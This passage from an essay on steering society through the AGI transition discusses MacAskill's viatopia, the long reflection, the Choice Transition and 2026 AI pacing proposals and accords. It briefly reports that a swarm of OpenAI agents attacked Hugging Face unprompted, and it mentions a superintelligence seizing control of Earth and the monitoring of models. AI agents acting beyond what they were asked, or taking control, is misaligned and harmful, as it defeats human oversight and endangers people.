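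But one in a million years is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. As far as we know, intelligence like ours has evolved only once on Earth, which is too little evidence to estimate how often it would happen again. Tarsney cites Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who found that plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the rest of the universe differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. A replacement might also be worse than humanity, though it might be better.

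The cause of extinction matters too. A pandemic that killed every human might leave other primates alive, and their descendants could have hundreds of millions of years to develop a civilisation. A superintelligence that killed everyone could prevent this by keeping control of Earth. It might also spread through space. In Tarsney's example, the aim is for the reachable universe to contain an intelligent civilisation, so a civilisation of such AIs could satisfy it with no humans left. The long-run loss would then depend on what the AIs valued and whether their own lives were worth living.

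## What makes a state of society worth aiming for?

If early choices can shape the long run, people need some idea of what to choose. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue what that good society looks like" once people share the world with trillions of AIs. Someone equally unsure could still work towards a best guess at the ideal society, deal with the most urgent problem first, or aim for an intermediate state from which good futures would be likely.

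### Aiming for a final ideal

Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) describes an island where people work six hours a day, elect their officials and tolerate one another's religions. Few people in Tudor England could have expected any of this, but many countries have since come close to all three. An ideal can give people something to demand long before anyone knows how to achieve it. But More's islanders also keep slaves, and they enslave any citizen who twice travels without permission.

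Cave (2026) argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that averting apocalypse is not enough. If AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want, and he recommends a pragmatic utopianism that combines humility with hope. An ideal lets people plan backwards from it. For example, those who want everyone to live well without a job have to ask who will own the machines, and that may be easier to settle before the machines exist. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of such ideals, adds that avoiding catastrophe is too broad a goal to guide people by itself, because an enormous variety of futures would meet it.

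In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill thinks utopias have a bad record. He points out that people in every generation since Plato have felt sure they knew the perfect society, but their mistakes were obvious to their descendants. A mistaken ideal would do more damage if AGI could make it permanent.

*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) reports that MacAskill also believes the best future is a very narrow target. If an excellent society depends on answering ten separate questions correctly, such as whether AIs have rights, someone with a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right has only a 3 per cent chance of getting all ten right. If more thought raised the chance for each question to 90 per cent, the chance for all ten would rise to 35 per cent. So if most mistakes are serious, it may be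 worth postponing the choice of an ideal, even for people whose present ideals are quite good.

### Fixing the next urgent problem

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers fight the worst present evils instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good. People who disagree about the ideal society can usually agree that hunger is bad, and a government can test a small reform and undo it if it fails. A plan to rebuild the whole of society requires a few rulers with great power, who will find it hard to listen to complaints. By the time they finish, people may no longer want the society they planned.

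The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better every year. If life improved by 1 per cent a year, it would be 2.7 times as good after a century, without anyone having to describe the result in advance.

MacAskill accepts that piecemeal engineering has a lot of merit, but he compares it to always stepping uphill, which may lead to the top of a low hill. He also expects superintelligence to create many huge problems at once. Piecemeal engineering gives little guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down so that people can become wiser and safer first. It may also favour quick gains over humanity's long-term prospects.

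Popper's supporters could reply that extinction is the most urgent evil, so they would work on many of the same problems as MacAskill. The two approaches differ most when a problem isn't yet urgent or its solution is hard to reverse. Suppose a country has too few doctors and one company offers an AI that could run every clinic. Accepting the offer would solve the urgent problem, but someone concerned about the long run might pay more for two competing systems and keep training doctors, so that the country could reverse the decision later.

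Piecemeal engineering also relies on learning from mistakes. This has worked well for drug safety and air travel, where people could investigate a failure and change the rules. It would work badly if a single mistake put a permanent institution in charge.

### How MacAskill defines viatopia

MacAskill's alternative is viatopia ("by way of this place"), an intermediate state that puts society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to see where they are.

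More exactly, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, which is roughly the best of 10,000 equally likely futures.

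For people who reject putting numbers on the value of a future, MacAskill suggests an alternative version, which defines a viatopia as a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The two versions can give different results, as the table shows for a best feasible outcome worth 100.

| What might happen | Expected value | Viatopia by expected value? | Viatopia by the version without numbers? |
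|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 60 | Yes | No |
| Certain 40 | 40 | No | No |
| 60% chance of 100, 40% chance of −50 | 40 | No | No |
| Certain 60 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 95% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 95 | Yes | Yes |

Under the expected-value definition, a society certain to reach 60 would count as a viatopia even if it could never change, which is hard to reconcile with a viatopia being a way station towards a near-best future. A society with a 40 per cent chance of extinction would also count if it was otherwise sure to reach 100. The definition without numbers excludes both societies, so it fits the ordinary meaning of "on track" better.

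MacAskill wants the idea to suit people with different moral views, so he defines an outcome as a society's whole history. Someone who thinks no future can be near-best if a dictator seized power to create it can therefore rate that history low, however happy people are at the end.

Nobody can calculate the expected value of a real society in this way. The definition explains what it means for a society to be in a good position, but people would need simpler signs to recognise such a society.

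### Features that pull against each other

MacAskill looks for such signs by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might similarly benefit from some things whatever future its members prefer. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk.

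He then adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and decisions should help people get what they value. The society should also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

Some of these features conflict. The biology that could end infectious disease could also help someone engineer a plague, so more technological ability may mean more catastrophic risk. One response is to let very few people control dangerous technology. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill says this view isn't insane, but he favours spreading power widely because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views.

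Trade can also close off options. A poor country might sell its future claims to other star systems to pay for hospitals today. Both sides could be pleased with the deal, but the country's descendants would have no say in it. Giving people what they value can also conflict with reflection, because many people don't want to reconsider their deepest beliefs. A devout parent might ask for an AI tutor that never raises doubts about the family's religion. Providing it would respect the parent's wishes but make the child less able to reflect.

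A list of good things doesn't specify how much of one to give up for another. MacAskill promised later essays on what viatopia might look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists his work to April 2026, including essays on world government and an international project to build AGI, but no further essay with "viatopia" in its title.

### Keeping options open requires some entrenchment

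The conflict between openness and stability is harder to avoid, because a society that rules nothing out can choose to end its own openness. Suppose a country holds an election every four years, and each election independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a government that wants to abolish elections. If one such government is enough to abolish them, elections have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving the next 20 votes. If abolition requires two such governments in a row, the chance of survival rises to about 96 per cent.

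But the same rule makes it harder to improve the constitution. If supporters of a useful reform have an even chance of winning each election, they will need two elections on average to win once and six to win twice in a row, so the average wait grows from eight years to 24. This delay might be acceptable in ordinary times but dangerous if AI changed society every few months.

After the Nazis used a law passed by parliament to end democracy, West Germany entrenched democracy and the protection of human dignity in its 1949 constitution, which forbids any amendment that would abolish them. This rule removes one option but protects voters' ability to keep changing policy on taxes, schools and foreign affairs.

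MacAskill makes a similar distinction in the interview with Wiblin when he compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiments. The comparison is useful, but the convention also fixed some outcomes. It prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it gave each state equal votes in the Senate, which no amendment can take away without that state's consent. These provisions protected slaveholders and small states, both of which were represented at the convention.

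Anyone designing a process for the age of AI would face similar choices about who can vote, whether AIs count as citizens, and who controls the machines that enforce the result. Entrenching elections, free speech and other ways to correct mistakes seems safer than entrenching particular policies, but it still commits later generations to some of their ancestors' judgements. MacAskill's earlier essay *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* partly accepts this, since it aims both to keep options open and to improve any lock-in that does occur.

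### What related proposals ask people to agree on

Ord and MacAskill proposed a long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity works out what is worth pursuing before committing itself. People would have to agree to wait. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a research agenda in which humanity waits perhaps tens of thousands of years before an irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars. *What is the "long reflection"?* collects suggested lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia, and he thinks superintelligence could make it much shorter.

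Anyone who cares mainly about the far future would lose little by waiting. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe makes about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies unreachable each year, so a wait of 10,000 years would lose only 0.0002 per cent. People alive today might see it differently, because they could lose almost everything they hoped to gain if the wait delayed, for example, a cure for ageing.

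Eric Drexler's Paretotopia requires people to cooperate but not to agree on values. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, as is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler argues that AI could create so much wealth that making sure that wealth is created matters more to most people than getting a larger share of it.

Suppose two countries have 50 units of wealth each, and AI could raise the total from 100 to 10,000. If they cooperate and share equally, each gets 5,000. One of them could instead try to seize 9,000, but it would be left with its original 50 if it failed. If every doubling of wealth is equally valuable to that country, the attempt is worthwhile only with at least an 89 per cent chance of success. If every extra unit is equally valuable, a chance of just over 55 per cent is enough. If the country mainly wants to be richer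 than its rival, sharing equally does not achieve that.

Paretotopia depends on what the most powerful people want and on how much AI can produce. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists further conditions. Nobody should gain a decisive advantage before agreements are in place, and anyone who attacks those who cooperate should stand to lose a lot. It also describes the risk of a "last scramble" for position just before the new wealth arrives, when countries would have the most reason to cheat.

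In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for one community to be best for everyone. He proposed a framework in which many communities pursue their own ideals, people can leave any community, and no community can impose its ideal on others. People would only have to agree on these rules. MacAskill suggests that this, too, could be a viatopia.

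Nozick's framework still needs someone to enforce the right to leave. If a community imprisons its members, a stronger authority has to free them, and no one can leave that authority. Children are also a problem because they don't choose where they grow up. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The ruling protected the community's way of life, but it also made it harder for those children to leave if they later wanted to.

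*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines how a framework of many communities, which people have the right to leave, could fail after AGI. If the communities are very open, one culture could spread until it replaces all the others, while very closed communities could use AI to screen every message from outside. A government might even design its citizens' minds so that they never wanted to leave, and their right to leave would then not protect them. Ramsahoye wants boundaries open enough for people and ideas to move and strong enough to prevent a hostile takeover, but gives no measure of how open that is.

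In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom suggested aiming for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state. A rocket in mid-air burns fuel at a rate it can't maintain. It could use less fuel and hover, but it would still fall when the fuel ran out, so it may do better to keep climbing until it reaches orbit. Humanity might likewise have to pass through dangerous conditions to reach a safe position. Under this proposal, people would agree on a direction and an order of development, for instance that wisdom and international cooperation should improve before the most dangerous technologies arrive. One drawback is that a trajectory, unlike a way station, may contain no safe place to stop and think.

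### Would a long reflection freeze society?

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 blog post. He argued that irreversible change is a normal part of life, because many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo, such as cities growing up around cars or languages dying out. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government much more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could then keep it going forever.

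Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity is supposed to remove the worst risks before it makes its most important decisions, but removing them may require such decisions. For instance, a world body strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI would already settle much of how people live. Stocker also doubts that people can do moral philosophy well cut off from ordinary life.

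*For A Deep Reflection* replies that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan, and agrees that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years. It defends the more modest aim of thinking carefully before transforming the universe. It also argues that AI could do a lot of thinking quickly, since a million AIs each working ten times as fast as a person would do ten million years' worth of thinking in a year.

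But more thinking may not be enough. In November 2026 Stefan Torges of Forethought argued that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". Someone could read a summary of every argument about what children owe their parents in an afternoon, but the experience of caring for a dying parent can't be sped up. If people's values change mainly through experience, advice from faster machines won't speed up that change much.

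Hanson's objection is stronger against plans to prevent irreversible change in general than against postponing a few specific decisions while the rest of life continues. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside disputes over who owns the continent, and scientists have worked there since without a world government. The treaty may have lasted partly because nobody could make much money from Antarctica. A similar delay in claiming other star systems would be easiest to arrange before anyone can reach them.

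*Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) describes another alternative, proposed by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Institutions would reflect carefully before each important step, rather than settling everything in one reflection. This avoids having to decide when the reflection is finished. But a series of sensible steps can still lead somewhere nobody would have chosen, so people would occasionally have to look at the whole path.

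### Is there any "we" that could choose?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that MacAskill leaves it unclear whom he means by "we". The reader argued that if humanity could hold a productive discussion about where it wants to go, it would already have done so, and that expecting agreement is "an intellectual utopianism in itself". Another doubted that the public would want to slow down long enough to have the discussion.

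A target can still be useful if not everyone agrees on it. For example, a minister choosing between two AI contracts could prefer the one that is easier to cancel, and a company could refuse to build a system that would help its government abolish elections. Arel also points out that most people are content with a good life, even if it isn't the best possible one, so they might accept a reasonable compromise if AI made everyone much richer.

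Some features of a viatopia need wide cooperation. As Arel recognises, a country that restrained AI on its own might fall behind others that didn't. Arel is encouraged that AI leaders signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, which call for safe AI whose benefits everyone shares. This is weak evidence of cooperation, because signing a statement takes little effort and several signatories have since raced one another to build more powerful systems.

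### Whose values does the target reflect?

Most prominent visions of life after AGI come from the people building it or from a small group of philosophers. Cave's essay, for example, appeared on the website of Google DeepMind's institute. In 2022 The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* linked MacAskill's ideas to Silicon Valley's outlook and noted that Elon Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy". People with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same problems, although Musk's approval doesn't make an idea wrong.

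Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, makes the more serious charge that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. (Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce overall.) A society that took this gamble would not meet MacAskill's list, which includes very low catastrophic risk. But his definition by expected value could allow the gamble. Someone who thinks a universe of happy AIs and no people would be worth 100 could call a society certain to produce it a viatopia. The definition doesn't specify which futures are valuable, and Hendrycks and his opponents disagree about that.

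The features on the list aren't neutral either. Academics tend to admire a society in which the better argument wins. Someone who believes that God has already revealed the truth may think endless debate leads people away from it. MacAskill could reply that believers also benefit when others can't impose a religion on them. That gives them a good reason to accept the arrangement as a compromise, but it doesn't show that they share the ideal behind it.

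*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its makers can keep people safe. A target that took superintelligence for granted would leave out the option of not building it. Viatopia needn't take it for granted, since a society could keep more futures open by waiting, although MacAskill presents viatopia as a guide to a transition he thinks has already begun.

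One remedy is to ask more people what future they would want. Huang's essay *Beyond optimization* opens a series in which writers from outside the usual debate about AI describe theirs. The editors still choose the writers and ask for something hopeful, so the series can widen the discussion but not represent the public.

Yudkowsky has proposed that a powerful AI could work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes strongly agreed and would stop if it found no agreement. This could reduce the influence of any one author's opinions. But the designers would still have to decide whose wishes count, including whether animals and AIs should be included. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also points out that nobody could easily check whether the AI had worked out the wishes correctly.

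### Could markets or voters decide instead?

Relying on markets doesn't remove the need to choose a target, though some people think markets can find good outcomes without one. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. The conditions include no monopolies and no harm to third parties, such as pollution. But a world where one person owns almost everything can be efficient, since any redistribution would make the owner worse off. Economists have also proved that, under somewhat stronger conditions, markets can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way, but someone still has to decide which redistribution is right.

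Markets also respond only to people who can pay. Future generations can't bid for anything, and if AI made most people's work worthless, people without property could bid for very little. So markets could be an important part of a viatopia, but they can't determine who should own what when it begins.

Democratic politics has a better claim to decide, because people should have a say in the rules they live under. Popper valued democracy mainly because it lets citizens remove bad rulers without violence, which is also a reason to protect it while so much else is uncertain. But voters need proposals to choose between, and writers such as MacAskill can supply them, just as parties and campaigners do. In 2016 Ireland asked an assembly of 99 citizens, selected to reflect the population, to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. After hearing from experts and campaigners, the members recommended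 change, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly could consider what AI should never make permanent, but its members could speak only for their own country, and people in every other country would also have to live with the results.

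## Who could steer the transition, and by what means?

People who agreed on a good society would still need a way to get there. Groups have built railways across continents and wiped out smallpox, but nobody has steered a whole civilisation over the long run. In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas ask what that would take and whether AI makes it likely.

### From blind forces to deliberate choice

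Cotton-Barratt and Douglas compare what a good explanation of events would mention at different times. Ten billion years ago, it would have been mostly physics, such as galaxies forming. Ten million years ago, it would have been biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago, the spread of ideas and practices such as farming. Each gave rise to the next without any foresight. Even in human culture, people made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria, because they copied what worked.

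So far, people have planned well only on small and medium scales. The people of the 1870s presumably didn't want nuclear weapons and climate change for their great-great-grandchildren. Many such results come from markets and rivalries in which everyone pursues more immediate goals. For example, millions of separate decisions to buy meat have led to factory farms that many people find repugnant. Deliberate attempts to shape the future, such as communism, the US constitution and the campaign against slavery, have sometimes achieved a lot, but they all had important consequences that nobody expected.

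The Choice Transition is the point at which deliberate, farsighted steering comes to govern which new forces shape history. It would require a powerful person, or a powerful group able to act together, who could foresee how such forces emerge and cared about the long run. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the world falls far short of this today. Those steering wouldn't have to control everything, and there could be billions of them. A democracy whose voters understood the long-run effects of their decisions would qualify.

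*The Choice Transition* says that a Choice Transition is very likely at some point and that nobody is likely ever to reverse it, because whoever was steering could prevent the rise of any force that might replace them. This permanence is almost true by definition, since a group that lost control after fifty years would turn out not to have completed the transition. Whether any group could get that far is a factual question, and the essay offers a best guess without much evidence. One reader points out in a comment on the essay that every steering force since physics has been some kind of competition. Permanent steering would therefore mean controlling all competition forever, even among ideas within the steerers' own institutions. That would be hard for anyone who still wanted to learn, because learning involves trying things and keeping what works.

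Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also claim that locking in a society's values essentially requires a Choice Transition. The feedback between chatbots and users that Qiu and colleagues studied may be an exception, because it could fix people's opinions without anyone choosing them.

### What AI would change

AI could give people trying to steer the transition the foresight and ability to coordinate that they lack. Better forecasts would show them more of the consequences of a decision, and AI assistants could conduct thousands of negotiations at once and bring finished agreements to people for approval.

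AI could also concentrate power, because rulers would depend less on officials and workers. Fewer people would then have to agree on any action, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas note would make coordination simpler. Uncomfortably, the easiest way to steer the transition may therefore exclude most people from the decisions.

On the other hand, AI could strengthen the competitive pressures that leave little room for steering. A company can act on some principles today because its rivals can't expand overnight to take its customers, and because the people who run those rivals have consciences too. Rivals run by AI might be able to expand that quickly and might have no conscience. If AI also automated research, these changes could happen within a few years, and some groups might learn to steer the transition before others understood what had changed.

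The transition could be steered by a democratic world republic, a single dominant state, an immortal dictator, one AI, a coalition of AIs, or a broad coalition of people with AI assistants. An ideology could also steer it, if its followers made sure that only believers ever made important decisions. Some might win over most of the world, and others might seize control. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition forms before anyone can take over. They think this probably isn't feasible yet but may become so in time.

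They also cite a fear that C. S. Lewis expressed in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Each generation has some power over the next, but its children resist and change what they inherit. Lewis thought that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker than their ancestors, even if they had wonderful machines. This applies even to kind steerers, because a generation that gave all its descendants a love of justice would still have made that choice for them. Steerers who entrenched only elections and free speech would also have to decide how much later generations may change, and Lewis could object to that too.

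### Four ways to change where society ends up

People can influence which state a society settles into by changing its incentives, how difficult it is to leave a state, its starting position, or the speed of change. In the two-valley landscape used earlier to illustrate attractor states, these correspond to tilting the ground, raising or lowering the ridge, moving the ball before it starts to roll, and changing how fast the landscape shifts.

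Governments can change incentives by paying for some kinds of research and not others. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy now called differential technology development. For example, a government might fund research on detecting deception by AI models but not research on making them more capable. This doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI, and one country can start alone, since others will probably copy protection that works.

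It is often hard to tell which technologies protect people. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI safer, but it then helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race between companies. Public grants may also be too small to matter. If companies spend $100 billion on making models more capable and $1 billion on safety, another $1 billion from the government raises safety's share only from about 1 to 2 per cent. Making companies pay for harm could shift far more money to safety, though a company worth $100 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

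Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make a free society harder to overturn, which amounts to raising the ridge between it and other attractor states. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called his approach "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He favours tools that make attacks harder without giving anyone central control, such as encrypted messaging and air filters that stop infections from spreading indoors.

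The mathematics of noisy systems gives some support to the idea that modest improvements in defence could make a free society last much longer. When random shocks can knock a system out of its basin, the average time before they do grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding ridge, which here represents the strength of the society's defences. If the ridge is five times the strength of the noise, making it a fifth higher multiplies that time by about 2.7.

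But stronger defences also protect a state of society that people want to leave, and a dictator could use the same secure software to keep out dissidents. Defence may also fail against some weapons, because someone who designs a pathogen needs to find only one gap. Buterin himself suggested in 2025 that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Whoever controlled that ability would have the kind of central power that d/acc is meant to avoid.

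Starting position matters most near the ridge between attractor states. One way to improve it is to give governments and the public AI tools for forecasting and negotiation before more disruptive AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas imagine AI negotiators that exist for a single bargain. For example, one AI company might be able to tolerate a three-month delay and its rival a five-month delay, but neither will reveal its limit. An AI that both companies trusted could read their limits and announce that a joint delay of three months was acceptable to both. The companies could then delete the AI so that it couldn't leak either limit.

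There is some evidence that AI can help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model draft statements of common ground for small groups of British people discussing political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But the participants, unlike rival companies or armies, had little to lose by agreeing. Forecasting tools are limited because nobody can check a fifty-year forecast in time to learn from its mistakes. Both kinds of tool would also help whoever had the best ones, including a group that planned to seize power.

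Slowing change down alters the outcome only in some circumstances. Suppose new AI systems raise ten problems a year that need new laws, and a parliament can deal with six. After five years it has a backlog of 20. If the same 50 problems arrive over ten years, the parliament keeps up. But if it ignores them all, the slower pace only postpones the backlog. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks governments are already too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. One way to give governments more time would be to make companies wait before they use a new model to build its successor, but this would also delay new medicines and other benefits of AI.

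### What happened when the Dutch tried to steer

The Netherlands has made one of the longest deliberate attempts to steer a social and technical transition. In 2001 its government adopted "transition management", a method that Jan Rotmans, René Kemp and other researchers had developed, to move the country away from fossil fuels over a generation or more. The government brought together pioneers from companies, universities, campaign groups and ministries. They agreed on a broad picture of a sustainable energy supply, worked out several routes to it and tried these on a small scale. They were supposed to expand what worked, drop what didn't and revise the picture as they learned.

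By 2006 they had identified 26 routes. Some of the experiments did well, particularly among greenhouse growers, many of whom now heat their crops with hot water from deep wells. The energy system as a whole changed little. In 2010 renewable sources supplied about 4 per cent of Dutch energy, less than a third of the European Union's average, and companies were building three large coal-fired power stations. The government that took office that year turned to other policies. Renewable sources now produce about half of Dutch electricity, but cheaper solar panels and large subsidies probably explain most of this.

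A shock led to one of the biggest breaks with the old system. In 2018 the Dutch government decided to close the enormous gas field in the province of Groningen, after gas extraction had caused earthquakes that damaged thousands of houses there.

In *CAUTION! Transitions ahead* (2007), Elizabeth Shove and Gordon Walker argued that transition management treats managers as though they stood outside the society they manage. Choosing the goal and deciding who takes part are political acts, and the people who make these choices have interests of their own. For example, the head of Shell in the Netherlands chaired the task force that led the Dutch programme from 2005. Shove and Walker also thought the method neglected everyday habits. People in many countries went from a weekly bath to a daily shower within a few decades, which greatly increased their use of hot water, although no ministry had planned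 the change.

Rotmans and Kemp replied that they had never claimed full control and that they expected people to dispute and revise the goals. This makes the method more reasonable but harder to test, since its supporters can count any failure as a lesson. People who want to steer AI also face a harder task than the Dutch did, with less time and no single government in charge.

### Attempts to set the pace of AI in 2026

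In 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for slower progress in a non-binding open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood among the companies to a motor race under a yellow flag, when no driver may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators almost as much access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of development, and that their governments seek an agreement with China. He thought an extra year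 or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, because researchers can now study models powerful enough to show what goes wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for legislation but described a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposal would let regulators block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, although Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he suggests no values for these thresholds. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to wait 14 days, and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

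The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Dario Amodei's offer to slow down hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total.

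| Generations of models | Total delay at 14 days each | At 60 days each | At 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 weeks | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 12 weeks | 1 year | 1½ years |
| 12 | 24 weeks | 2 years | 3 years |

With six model generations, only the proposed legal wait would provide the year or two of delay that Amodei wants. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

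Häggström's comparison also assumes that drivers see no better at a lower speed. A delay could change where society ends up if researchers used it to learn how to recognise dangerous models. Otherwise, society would reach the same place a few months later. What Anthropic's staff do during the delay may therefore matter more than its length. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. But smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic can abandon these measures whenever it likes. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

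Amodei hopes good practices will spread in a "race to the top", as companies compete for staff who care about safety. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

OpenAI's proposal is more clearly about the destination. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), also published on 30 November, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model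 predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had ten equally likely options. Perplexity is precise if everyone uses the same test, but it doesn't show what a model would do with access to a bank account or a laboratory.

The proposal doesn't bind OpenAI's rivals, and a pause by one company may do little to slow the industry. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", but by late November it had released new models, according to *AI #196*. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's plan, points out that Google had meanwhile released four frontier models in about five weeks.

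In the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, use an independent outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge. The accord does not set how fast the transition should go or where it should lead. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The evaluator checks whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company with modest intentions could do well. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), but it creates no legal duties. Its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force has 120 days from early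 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could stop a runaway AI agent from starting a war by mistake, though it wouldn't slow AI development. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu points out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who staffs each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

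When Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This agreement bears more directly on where the transition ends up than any other that year, because soldiers can refuse orders. But Bessent described it in a television interview, and "involved" could mean as little as an officer having ten seconds to approve a list of targets.

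Slowing down could also make the outcome worse if it let an authoritarian country take the lead, as Amodei fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed their releases, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power might also slow progress less than one would expect. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its computing power loses less than a third of a step. These estimates are rough, but they weaken the argument that the United States can slow down only if China does.

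### The case against steering

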